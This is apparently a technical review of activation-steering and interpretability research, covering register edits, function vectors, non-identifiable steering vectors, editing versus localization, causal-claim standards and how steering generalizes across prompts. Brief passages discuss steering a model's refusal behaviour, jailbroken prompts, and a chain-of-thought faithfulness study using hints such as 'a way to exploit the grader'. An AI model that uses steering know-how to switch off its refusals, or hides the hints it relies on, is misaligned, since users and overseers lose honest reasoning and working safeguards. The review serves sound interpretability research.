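| Next move | Effect on the bit | Next bit from the printed state | Next bit from the edited state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Flips it | 1 | 0 |
| T | Keeps it | 0 | 1 |

On new examples, the model's next bit matched the edited state 80% of the time in Q8 and 91% in D8. Equally complex edits in random subspaces, or in directions outside the register, produced a match about 2% of the time. This rate is close to 0% rather than 50% because a model unaffected by the edit follows the printed bit. The edit reached its full effect with one of 3,584 dimensions in Q8 and two in D8.

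Whether a model computed from the edited bit depended on its training. The original model and a version trained to give only final answers did not compute from it, although a probe could read the current bit perfectly in all three models.

### Ruling out a supplied answer

In the move-swap test, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and changed the next move. In the table above, an edit that only favoured "0" would give the right result for Q and the wrong one for T. The model gave the bit that fitted the actual move more often than the bit that fitted the alternative move, by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8.

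An activation might also carry an answer from its original context. The prompt lists all the moves at the start, so the activation at the current bit may already contain information about the next bit. To test this, the researchers took the edit from a real example of the desired state whose next bit differed from the one the current move should produce. The model produced the bit required by the current move 80% of the time in Q8 and 90% in D8, so the edit mostly supplied the state rather than the example's next bit.

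The results were stronger in a second model, Mistral-7B. Agreement with the edited state was 93% in Q8 and 94% in D8, and the gaps in the two tests were 84–89 points. When Qwen wrote its own record instead of receiving a correct one, 90% of next bits in D8 still followed the edit, as did 84% of final answers. In Q8 the figures were 66% and 72%, and the 66% was below the 70% threshold the researchers had set in advance. They had to discard runs in which the model had already made a mistake, which left 46% of runs in Q8 and 77% in D8.

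The tests can't distinguish an edit to the state from an edit that reverses whatever the next output would have been. The hidden variable has only two values, so reversing the current bit always reverses the next one. A variable with three or more values would allow a stricter test.

Shih and colleagues also looked at how later layers read the bit. In Q8, cutting one attention connection in layer 22, from the current bit to the position where the model predicts the next bit, removed 94% of the effect. In D8, no single connection accounted for more than 24% of the effect, but cutting four together removed 69%.

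With these connections cut, the model still predicted about 80% of next bits correctly in unedited Q8 runs and 88% in D8. The researchers take this as a sign that the cuts did no general damage. But it also means the model has another way to work out the next bit, so the connections that carry the edit may not be essential in ordinary runs.

### Function vectors

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt. Given several words paired with their opposites, for instance, a model will often complete a new word with its opposite. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the activations that carry such a task:

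1. They averaged each attention head's output at the last token over many prompts with correct examples.
2. They ran the model on prompts with shuffled examples, which no longer demonstrate the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. This gave each head's indirect effect on the right answer.
3. They added together the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. The sum is the *function vector*.

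In GPT-J, an older open model, they used ten heads and added the vector about a third of the way through the network. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 90.8% on shuffled prompts, and from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts with no examples. (They counted only questions that the model could answer after ten correct examples.)

The same vector produces a different answer for each word, so it cannot be supplying the answer itself. Todd and colleagues conclude that it triggers a procedure the model already has. It may do so by recreating the activation that the model has when it learns the task from examples. Shih and colleagues call this the *correspondence hypothesis*.

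They first compared a function vector with the register edit in Q8. The vector was 2.19 times as long as the edit, and only 6–13% of its squared length lay in the register. Judging by outputs alone would have missed this difference, because the vector produced the desired next state 64% of the time and so looked like a slightly weaker version of the same edit.

They conclude that the vector is not a direct write to the register, but it may still work partly by changing the register. The typical cosine similarity between the two edits was 0.254. At that similarity, a vector 2.19 times as long as the register edit has a component along it that is about 2.19 × 0.254 = 0.56 times the edit's length. The vector therefore contains more than half of the register edit, along with much else. Removing that component would show how much of the vector's effect depends on the register.

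### Comparing the vector with the natural activation

To test the correspondence hypothesis directly, Shih and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B put verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B translate English words into Spanish. Each model had 64 test prompts, and each prompt had a correct version and a shuffled one. In a shuffled translation prompt, "dog" might be paired with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". All edits started from the shuffled version.

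They measured how much an edit raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong answer from the same task, then divided by the gain from a reference edit:

effect = average gain from the edit / average gain from the reference

The reference edit copies the last token's activation from the correct run at the chosen layer and every later layer. It almost always works because it also overwrites the final activation, from which the model computes its output. An effect of 1 therefore roughly means the edit being tested helped as much as correct examples would.

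If the hypothesis holds, copying the natural activation at only the chosen layer should work. The function vector should also work when scaled down to the length of the natural change between the shuffled and correct runs.

| Edit to the shuffled run | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Natural activation copied at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
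| Function vector scaled down to natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |

Neither prediction held. At the strength where it worked, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so it doesn't recreate the natural activation at that layer.

In Qwen, the effect may be proportional to the vector's length. Making the vector about 77 times as long multiplied the effect by about 75, but the smaller effect is too uncertain to confirm this (its 95% interval runs from just below 0 to 0.016). If the effect is proportional, a vector of natural length has very little effect, and the researcher gets a useful one by making the vector many times longer.

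With vectors this long, it is natural to ask whether the direction matters at all, which is a question about specificity. Shih and colleagues therefore tried other directions at the same length:

| Direction | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Natural change for the same prompt | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change on other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
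| Function vector for the other task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

In Llama, only the right function vector clearly worked. In Qwen, the vector for translating into Spanish helped with the past tense at least as much as the past-tense vector did. The wrong answers were also past-tense verbs, so making past-tense verbs more likely in general would not explain the improvement. All these vectors may make Qwen rely less on the misleading examples, but the experiment doesn't test this.

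### Subtracting the vector later

Adding a large vector might still create a proper state if the next few layers converted the vector into one. Shih and colleagues tested this by adding a vector at its usual layer and subtracting it at a later one. The subtraction left in place any changes that the layers in between had made, so the effect should survive if those layers had already turned the vector into a separate representation of the task.

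They did this with seven vectors in each model. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they waited until a late layer. Much of the effect first survived at layers 22–24 of 28 in Qwen and 18–25 of 32 in Llama.

This makes an early conversion unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that the vector is a state. A state can also stay unchanged in an activation until a late layer uses it. In Q8, the edit to the hidden bit enters at layer 12 and has most of its effect through a connection in layer 22. Subtracting the edit at layer 20 would probably also remove most of its effect, even though it is the researchers' best example of a state.

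### Relabelling the answers

Another possibility is that the vector represents something like "the correct answer". To test this, Shih and colleagues had the models answer with one of two arbitrary labels, and switched which label stood for the correct answer. Let g₀ be the vector's effect on the preference for label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the same effect when label 1 is correct. Then

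S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2

S is the part of the effect that follows the correct answer, and T is the part that stays with a particular label. A vector that represented "the correct answer" would give a positive S and a T near zero. In Qwen, S was −0.315 and T was −1.094. In Llama, S was −0.250 and T was 0.225.

Working backwards gives g₀ of about −1.41 and g₁ of about −0.78 in Qwen, so the vectors pushed the model towards label 1 whether or not that label was correct. Without steering, Llama chose the right label only 70% of the time on the relabelled task, but S was even more negative on the questions it could answer under both labellings.

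This rules out a general signal for the correct answer, but not a state that represents the task. The vectors came from prompts whose answers were words, and a state that represents "put this verb into the past tense" would not necessarily help a model choose between arbitrary labels.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer version of the test in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, because they built their vectors from prompts that already used labels. In their main task, the model judged behaviour as taboo, normal or expected by answering A, B or C. They built vectors with one assignment of letters to judgements and tested them with the other five. The push towards the original letter ranged from 3.00 to 4.13 in log-probability, compared with −0.97 to 2.18 for the push towards the original meaning.

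When researchers replaced the letters with X, Y and Z, a vector that had favoured C tended to favour Z, even if Z appeared in a different row. On another set of moral judgements, however, the vectors mostly followed the meaning of the answers, so researchers need to run the test for each vector and task.

### Three interpretations of an edit

Shih and colleagues set out three increasingly strong interpretations of an edit that changes a model's answer, with the evidence that each requires:

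| Interpretation | Test | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on the output | Apply the edit at the very end of the network | The edit itself changes the answer |
| Downstream control | Apply the edit before later layers | Later computation responds to the edit |
| Computational state | Write in a different value, vary the next operation and check the resulting state | Later computation uses the value according to the variable's rule |

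The register edit meets the strongest standard. The function vectors in the language tasks meet the standard for downstream control. Adding them only after the last layer had no clear effect, but the researchers don't rely on this result because another part of that experiment fell outside its numerical tolerance. The researchers could not test whether the function vectors also meet the strongest standard, because nobody knows which variable the model would be updating or by what rule.

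Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, offer a way to look for states without labelling them in advance. They distinguish activations by how the model responds to later requests, such as to compare, verify or invert something, so two activations that lead to the same answer now can still count as different states.

An edit can meet even the strongest standard without the model storing the variable at the edited location in ordinary runs. Suppose the three-number network also had a setting that determined whether it replied in the prompt's language or in the other one. On an English prompt, adding 1 to a2 would produce Spanish if the setting were "same language" and English if it were "other language", just as a Spanish prompt would. The edit would pass the test for a state even though a2 never varies on ordinary prompts. The register edit is less open to this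 objection because it comes from differences between averages over ordinary runs.

### Why copying one activation may fail

It is easy to read too much into the natural activation's failure to produce the task. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer in each model (layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama), which they chose because the function vector worked well there. The heads whose outputs make up the vectors are in later layers, 16–18 in Qwen and 13 in Llama.

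The researchers copied the natural activation at a layer before these heads had run. The heads could still attend to the shuffled examples, because the edit changed only the last token. We would therefore expect the copy to have little effect even if the model forms a proper representation of the task a few layers later. The researchers accept that such a state could exist at another layer or position, or be spread over several. Their result is strong evidence only that the vector doesn't recreate the natural activation where they added it.

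In an earlier study, copying one activation did work. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models examples such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by an unrelated word, such as "Plum →". They copied the middle-layer activation at the last arrow into a run on "Corn →" with no examples. Across 18 tasks, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples, compared with 10–20% without the copied activation.

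If the activation had supplied an answer, the model would have named the colour of plums. The experiment therefore resembles the conflicting-continuation test, with a task in place of the hidden bit. Even when the model was given examples of a different task, it did the copied task 77–95% of the time. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests a more modest reading, in which such an activation works like a single representative example.

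Steering vectors do not always have to be dozens of times longer than a natural change. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built vectors from the difference between average activations with and without examples, and tried multiples from 0.5 to 5. Steering reached 82–98% accuracy on the past tense in six models. Adding examples probably changes an activation more than unshuffling them does, so these multiples are not directly comparable with 77 and 26.

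Copying a single activation may not work for some tasks. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* reports that the 2024 experiments reproduced the method's success on a factual knowledge task but not on a categorization task. The researchers also tried copying activations at several positions, because the model may store parts of the rule at different examples.

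## Many different edits with the same effect

In Qwen, the function vector for the wrong task worked as well as the one for the right task. If several edits have the same effect, we can't tell from the success of one which of them, if any, resembles what the model normally does.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors always have this problem, because infinitely many vectors pointing in different directions change the output in the same way. They conclude that steering vectors are *non-identifiable*, meaning that the evidence fits more than one vector.

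### Directions that the output ignores

For a small edit, the output changes roughly in proportion to the vector:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Here o lists the model's output scores, one for each token it knows. J is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each score responds to a small change in each number of the activation h. If a vector v₀ has no effect on any score, then Jv₀ = 0 and

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

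Steering with v + v₀ therefore gives the same output as steering with v. The vectors that J maps to zero form its *null space*. If the null space contains a nonzero vector, we can add any multiple of it to v, so infinitely many edits have the same effect as v.

In the three-number network, the language score is exactly linear, and the null space contains every vector for which 2·a1 + 4·a2 = 0. All of these edits raise the score by 2:

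| Vector added | Change in score |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2·1 = 2 |
| (0, 0.5, 0) | 4·0.5 = 2 |
| (1, 0, 5) | 2·1 = 2 |
| (−1, 1, 0) | −2·1 + 4·1 = 2 |

The first and last vectors even point partly in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.71.

In a language model, J may have no null space. It has about 50,000 rows, one for each token, and about 4,000 columns, one for each number in the activation, so every direction could affect some score. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect far fewer than 4,000 directions to have a noticeable effect. The others would then have a small effect, and the vectors would be only approximately equivalent. The problem is worse for a researcher who measures only one number, such as how formal a reply is, because in the linear case an edit changes that number only through its component along one direction.

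The output must also be insensitive to the same direction on every prompt. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the output depended only on the first number on one prompt and only on the second on another. Each prompt would have a null direction, but they would have none in common. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that more prompts don't help if they all have the same null directions, and give an example where the output depends on the same 3,200 of 4,096 dimensions on every prompt. Whether real prompts overlap this much is an empirical question. Shafran and Geva found that the most influential directions change with the context, which suggests that the shared null space is smaller than the null space for any one prompt.

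Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the null space from the covariance of activations, not from J. Their method finds directions along which activations rarely vary, which may differ from the directions that have no effect on the output. In the three-number network, it would pick out a2, which has the strongest effect on the language, and miss a3, which has none.

### Adding a random perpendicular vector

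To test the argument, they built steering vectors for formality, politeness and humour in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each vector v was the average difference between activations on 50 pairs of prompts, such as a request for a professional email and a request for a text to a friend. They then compared replies generated with v and with v + v⊥, where v⊥ is a random vector at right angles to v. They scored the replies using simple rules based on word choice and sentence length.

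They report the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a d below 0.2 is negligible. The mean effect sizes were 0.119 and 0.131 (another version of the paper gives 0.080 and 0.100), so adding the random vector hardly changed the scores.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because v⊥ may have been short compared with v. In one version of the test, v⊥ has length 1 and the length of v is not stated. If v had length 10, adding v⊥ would turn it by less than 6 degrees. In the other version, Venkatesh and Kurapath chose the length of v⊥ so that v + v⊥ was about as long as v. Adding a perpendicular vector always makes v longer, so v⊥ must have been fairly short. For example, if v + v⊥ was at most 5% longer than v, then v⊥ was at most about 32% as long as v.

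The size of v's own effect also matters, because two edits that do almost nothing will look alike. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that steering with the perpendicular vector alone had 96–102% of the effect they measured for v. They count this as further evidence of equivalence, but by their own argument the output is insensitive to the perpendicular vector, so it should do nothing by itself. More likely, neither vector changed the scores much. Many scores were probably also near the top of the scale, as they acknowledge. Raj's steering vectors, by contrast, did far better on average than random vectors of the same length.

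The output scores show more directly that the random directions affected the model's output. A perpendicular vector as long as v changed these scores 0.54 to 1.05 times as much as v did, whereas a null direction would not change them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also calculate a ratio:

R = ‖o(v) − o(v + v⊥)‖ / ‖o(v) − o(v_rand)‖

Here o(v) is the output when steering with v, and v_rand is a random vector of the same length as v. R ranged from 0.49 to 0.90, and the paper takes values below 1 as support for equivalence. But the distance from v to v + v⊥ equals the length of v, while the distance from v to v_rand is about √2 times that, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If the output responded equally to every direction, R would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is close to the average of 0.70 across the six reported values.

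They also report similar effects from steering vectors with cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32. Two vectors with exactly the same linear effect must share the part that the output responds to. Suppose the vectors are equally long and this part makes up a share s of their squared length. Their cosine similarity is lowest when the remaining parts are exactly opposed:

s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

A similarity of −0.54 therefore requires s to be at most 0.23, so at least 77% of each vector would lie in the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that only 20–25% of a random vector lies there. The two vectors probably either had little effect or changed the output in different ways that the scoring did not distinguish.

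The mathematical argument is sound within its assumptions, but these experiments don't show how many very different vectors are equivalent in practice.

### Choosing the shortest equivalent vector

In the linear case, one vector in the infinite set is a natural choice. Any v is the sum of a part in the null space and a part perpendicular to it. All the equivalent vectors have the same perpendicular part, which is itself the shortest vector in the set. A researcher could therefore report that part, much as we write a fraction in its lowest terms.

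Suppose the Spanish prompts in a dataset are also about different topics from the English ones, so the average difference is (1, 0, 3). The output depends only on the component along (1, 2, 0), so the shortest equivalent is

[(1, 0, 3)·(1, 2, 0)/5] × (1, 2, 0) = (0.2, 0.4, 0)

This correctly discards a3, which has no effect on the language. But it also replaces a1 with the mixed direction, most of which is dormant, so a unique answer can still be wrong.

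We can fix this by also requiring that the vector be a difference between natural activations. Its a2 component must then be 0, and the shortest vector that raises the score by 2 is (1, 0, 0). Requiring naturalness alone isn't enough either, since that would also allow (1, 0, 3).

Venkatesh and Kurapath list other assumptions that could make steering vectors identifiable, though they warn that these are strong. One is that the true vector is sparse, with most of its entries zero. To find it, they propose minimising the sum of the entries' absolute values. In the three-number network, this selects (0, 0.5, 0), which uses only the dormant number. Another assumption is that the underlying concepts vary independently. This one works better here. If language and topic are independent across prompts, a method that looks for independent sources of variation should find a1 and a3 and leave out a2,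 which never varies.

### Whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located

Edits at different places in the model can also work. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used 652 facts known to GPT-J to test whether the place where a model seems to store a fact is the best place to change it.

The researchers use causal tracing, a kind of denoising, to locate a fact. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measure how much of the lost probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

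They then used ROME, which edits a model's weights rather than its activations, to make GPT-J give a false answer. If tracing finds where to edit, ROME should work better in layers with large tracing effects. But the correlation between tracing effect and ROME's success was close to zero in most layers, and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, which ROME edits by default. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

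ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects ROME's lower score at the last layer. But this strengthens the main point, because if an edit succeeds at almost every layer, its success at one layer can't show that the model stores the fact there.

Hase and colleagues also tried a task more like tracing, in which they edited the weights to make the model give the true answer despite the noise. The tracing results were then somewhat related to how well the edits worked, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

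### Optimal edits at random attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked a similar question about activation edits. They first repeated an earlier experiment on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and steered each one using the average difference between its activations on true and false answers. They scored the model's replies by multiplying each reply's truthfulness rating by its informativeness rating.

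They then did the same with 16 random heads and repeated this 16 times. The heads chosen by probing did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. On this evidence, the 16 chosen heads seem special.

But the difference might only reflect how the researchers built the edits. Where a probe works poorly, the average difference between true and false answers may be mostly noise, so steering along it would fail even if a better edit at that head would work. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads:

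r′ = r + (a·o) Σ W_h b_h

Here r is the main stream after the layer, o contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, and W_h maps the output of head h into the stream. The vector b_h is the edit at head h, and a·o sets its strength. Both a and b were trained to make true answers more likely than false ones, and b_h could be non-zero only at the chosen heads.

With these edits, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. In many cases, the random heads that had failed before also did about as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had an accurate probe. They conclude that a successful local edit provides "little to no evidence" that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

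This is a serious problem for anyone who locates a behaviour by searching for an edit that works. But the edits were less local than they sound. Restricting b limits which heads an edit changes directly, but a can still use the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. The strength of an edit at one head can therefore depend on the other 31. Wang and Veitch chose this design to get closer to the best possible edit, but a constant strength would make a stricter test of whether one head is enough.

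Edits at different heads may produce the same behaviour through the same mechanism. Every head adds its output to the residual stream, so these edits can give later layers much the same signal. The experiment shows that no single head has exclusive control over truthfulness, but not whether the successful edits all act on one downstream variable.

The heads chosen by probing also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to give true answers a higher probability than false ones. Wang and Veitch suggest these heads may affect what the model "knows" more than what it writes, but they don't consider this rigorous evidence of location either.

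### Stating what the evidence leaves open

Joshi and colleagues think researchers should expect this kind of ambiguity and report it. For any causal claim, they ask researchers to state three things:

- The *estimand*, which is the exact quantity the claim is about.
- The *intervention class*, which is the set of changes that would reveal it.
- The *equivalence class*, which is the set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart.

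Suppose a researcher steers the three-number network only on English prompts and only along the mixed direction (1, 2, 0)/√5. The estimand is how much this changes the language of the reply. The results would fit at least three hypotheses about the score, but edits to a1 and a2 separately would distinguish them:

| Hypothesis | 1 unit along mixed direction | Add 0.6 to a1 | Add 0.6 to a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
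| 2·a1 + 4·a2 − 1 | Spanish (3.47) | Spanish (0.2) | Spanish (1.4) |
| 10·a1 − 1 | Spanish (3.47) | Spanish (5) | English (−1) |
| 5·a2 − 1 | Spanish (3.47) | English (−1) | Spanish (2) |

The extra edits rule out every formula except the true one. They don't show whether Spanish prompts raise the score through a1 or a2, but the researcher can learn this by recording activations on ordinary prompts.

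Joshi and colleagues connect such claims to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions. Their example is refusal:

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | Refusal can be predicted from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | Editing here changes refusal under the tested conditions |
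| Counterfactual | On this jailbroken prompt, which change would have caused a refusal? | This change would have caused a refusal on this run |

Evidence at one level does not by itself justify claims at a higher level. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. That count depends on how we read words such as "encodes", which some researchers may use only out of habit.

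Steering is one of Joshi and colleagues' case studies. If refusals become more common as α increases, the researcher has shown that v controls refusal under the tested conditions. The claim that the model has a refusal variable needs more evidence, because v may mix several concepts, be one of many vectors that work, or rely on a shortcut the model doesn't normally use. For that claim, they want evidence that v works on other data, has specific effects, and combines with the model's other computations as a causal abstraction predicts.

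### Rerunning the same prompt

Joshi and colleagues also say that counterfactual claims are "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. Medicine has the same difficulty. Once a patient has taken a drug and recovered, we can't see what would have happened without it. A trial can show that the drug helps on average, but not whether this patient needed it.

A neural network doesn't have this problem in the same form. A researcher can run it again with the same prompt, weights and random numbers, and change only one activation. If the original run complied and the edited run refuses, we know the edit caused the refusal on this prompt.

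An average can stay the same even when an edit changes many individual responses. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of prompts both before and after an edit. The edit may have done nothing, or it may have turned some refusals into answers and the same number of answers into refusals. Comparing the responses to each prompt before and after the edit shows which happened.

Joshi and colleagues accept a claim of this kind about a single run in their refusal example, so their pessimism makes most sense for claims about concepts. For example, the question "Would the model have refused if it had believed the request was harmful?" does not specify which activations to change or what to hold fixed. Different choices could give different answers, and we can't determine which choice matches the question by rerunning the network. Joshi and colleagues raise this problem when they ask under what conditions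 activation patching gives the right counterfactual answer.

The question "Was this component necessary?" is ambiguous in a similar way. We can ablate the component on one prompt and see whether the output changes, but we have to decide whether to let backup components respond or freeze them at their original values. We can test either version of the question, as long as we specify which one we mean.

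### Explaining by what the edits share

If many edits are equivalent, a researcher can explain the behaviour by what the edits have in common instead of choosing one of them. Joshi and colleagues defend a similar view of identifiability. They hold that researchers identify the structure that all the equivalent descriptions share, much as Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same geometry. They also think the right degree of precision depends on the task. Steering may only require identifying a group of directions that together carry a concept, whereas editing individual facts requires finding separate elements.

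This seems right for explaining why the edits work. Every edit that makes the three-number network reply in Spanish raises 2·a1 + 4·a2 above 1. That is a real feature of the network, and it explains the edits' success better than a list of vectors would. In the linear case, this account also answers Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument, because equivalent vectors differ only in ways that don't affect the output.

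However, what the edits share may be too close to the behaviour itself to explain much. Ten edits that cause refusals all make words of refusal more likely, but so does anything else that causes a refusal. Finding that all ten raise the same projection in a middle layer, well before the layers that determine the model's wording, would be more informative. To test whether the edits depend on that projection, a researcher could hold it at its unedited value and apply each edit again. Any edits that stop working depend on the projection, and the rest cause refusals some other way.

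The same test can show whether ordinary behaviour depends on the same variable as the edits. If holding the projection at its value for a harmless prompt also stops the model from refusing harmful requests, the model's normal refusals depend on the projection too. In the three-number network, holding the score at −1 would block both the effect of an edit to a2 and the usual effect of a Spanish prompt. The score therefore helps explain both effects, although the prompt raises it through a1 and the edit raises it through a2.

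## Whether the edit works beyond the prompts it was found on

In the three-number network, an edit that works on one English prompt works on all of them, because the formula for the score never changes. Language models are less uniform, so an edit found using prompts about restaurants might fail, or even have the opposite effect, on prompts about politics. How much this matters depends on whether the researcher wants to explain one reply or the model's general behaviour.

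### Stability and breadth

For Woodward, a background circumstance is anything that the claim "X causes Y" doesn't specify. In "adding v makes the model agree with the user", the prompt's topic, wording and language are all background circumstances. A causal claim is stable to the extent that it holds across many of them, especially the ones we consider important. We can therefore test stability by trying other prompts, but not by trying other coefficients, because the coefficient is part of the cause.

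Blanchard and colleagues argue that stability combines two virtues, breadth and guidance. One claim is *broader* than another if it holds wherever the other does and in some further circumstances. Suppose a gene makes people take risks. "The gene causes risk-taking" is broader than "the gene causes bungee-jumping", which holds only for people who can afford bungee-jumping and live near a place that offers it. A claim has more *guidance* if it states the conditions under which it holds. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" and "high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" are true of the same patients, but only the second identifies those patients.

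If an edit fails on some prompts, a researcher can look for a more general description of its effect or state where it works. For example, if a vector v makes a model praise poems but not business plans, the accurate claim may be "v increases praise for creative writing".

### One reply or a general tendency

An explanation of a single event only has to hold in the circumstances of that event, so v can explain why the model refused in one edited run even if v has no effect on any other prompt.

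"This model flatters its users" is a claim about many prompts, so an explanation of the flattery has to cover many prompts too. A vector that affects the model's response to only one prompt in ten can't explain flattery on the other nine.

Breadth isn't enough, though. An edit to a2 works on every English prompt but doesn't explain the network's usual Spanish replies.

### How much steering varies between prompts

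Averages are a poor guide to this, and the most useful studies compare each prompt with and without the edit. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave models multiple-choice questions along with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. They then steered the models to mention the hint in their written reasoning. The results for Gemma-3 12B on new, very difficult science questions were:

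| Hint | Started mentioning it | Stopped mentioning it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 22% | 16% | +6 points |
| Hidden metadata | 19% | 15% | +4 points |
| A way to exploit the grader | 15% | 15% | +1 point |
| An unethical insider tip | 28% | 9% | +18 points |

(Some net changes differ slightly because of rounding.) In the third row, the average change is close to zero, but the vector changed about 30% of the replies. This doesn't prove that the prompts fall into two groups with opposite responses, because any disturbance can send a long chain of reasoning down a different path. Random vectors of the same length, like Raj's controls, would show how often that happens.

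Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, avoided this problem by measuring the scores of the two possible answers. They used 36 datasets and an older model, Llama-2-7B-chat. On about a third of the test prompts, the vector made the intended answer less likely relative to the alternative. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. These figures include shifts too small to change the answer. A direction unrelated to the behaviour would also move about half of the prompts the wrong way, so 50% may only mean that the vector did not capture the behaviour.

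*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that steering at ordinary strengths had little effect on about a quarter of prompts. A much larger coefficient worked on nearly all of these, but often made the replies incoherent or irrelevant.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to analyse these reversals prompt by prompt, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested 40 datasets on two models, and in several datasets steering shifted the model's behaviour the wrong way on almost half of the prompts. Some datasets had two distinct clusters of prompts, one of which responded in the opposite direction.

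Part of the variation came from the layout of the questions. The researchers had balanced the answer letters when they built the vectors, but some vectors still worked better when the intended answer was B, and others when it was A. The relabelling test used by Shih and colleagues is one way to detect this dependence on the label.

### New instructions, languages and datasets

Tan and colleagues also added instructions telling the models to show more or less of the behaviour. Vectors that worked well without these instructions tended to work well with them (a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen), though steering was weaker on average.

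An edit can also keep its main effect while its side effects grow. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested interventions in English and then in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. In Gemma-2-2B, adding a vector v, a simple difference between averages, raised the score for the intended concept by 0.31 points out of 2 both in English and in the other languages. But the loss in relevance grew from 0.27 points in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss in fluency grew from 0.26 to 0.58. The claim that adding v introduces the concept therefore generalizes across these languages, at least on average, but the stronger claim that it does so without ruining the reply does not.

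When a vector fails on new prompts, the vector may be wrong, or the prompts may be hard to steer. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues separated these possibilities by building vectors on three datasets and testing each vector on all three. A transferred vector's effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the vector built for the test dataset, but only at 0.22 with its effect on the dataset it came from. The 0.97 is inflated because both measurements used the same questions. With different questions the correlation fell to 0.75, though part of that drop came from using samples half as large.

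In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from two datasets where steering had little effect still had a small effect on the third. A failure on some prompts may therefore mean that those prompts lack a condition the edit needs. (The layer also varied between vectors, so these results don't isolate the effect of the dataset.)

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tried to predict from unedited activations which vectors would work on new prompts. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

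SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

Here μ is the steering vector, the difference between the average activations with and without the behaviour. The two terms in the denominator measure how much activations vary within each group. Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with the average strength of steering on held-out prompts.

In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio closely tracked how well μ recovered that direction. A low ratio therefore means that μ may be a poor estimate, but a good direction may still exist. In the three-number network, large differences in a3 between topics would make the ratio tiny, even though adding 1 to a1 works on every English prompt.

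### Where the vector comes from

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept how they applied the edit fixed and changed only the activations they built it from. They steered three models towards 20 targets, such as mentioning cats, sounding angry or refusing to answer. The test questions, such as "What supports creativity?", did not name the target. They counted a reply as a success if it showed the target behaviour and was still readable.

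| Source text | Activations used | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | Last token | 47.6% |
| Instruction, question and answer | Average of all tokens | 42.6% |
| Answer only | Average of all tokens | 19.8% |

An answer full of emojis was a poor source for an emoji vector. Ye and colleagues think the best activations come from just before the model produces the behaviour, when it is preparing to do so. Activations from a finished answer mostly reflect what the model has already written.

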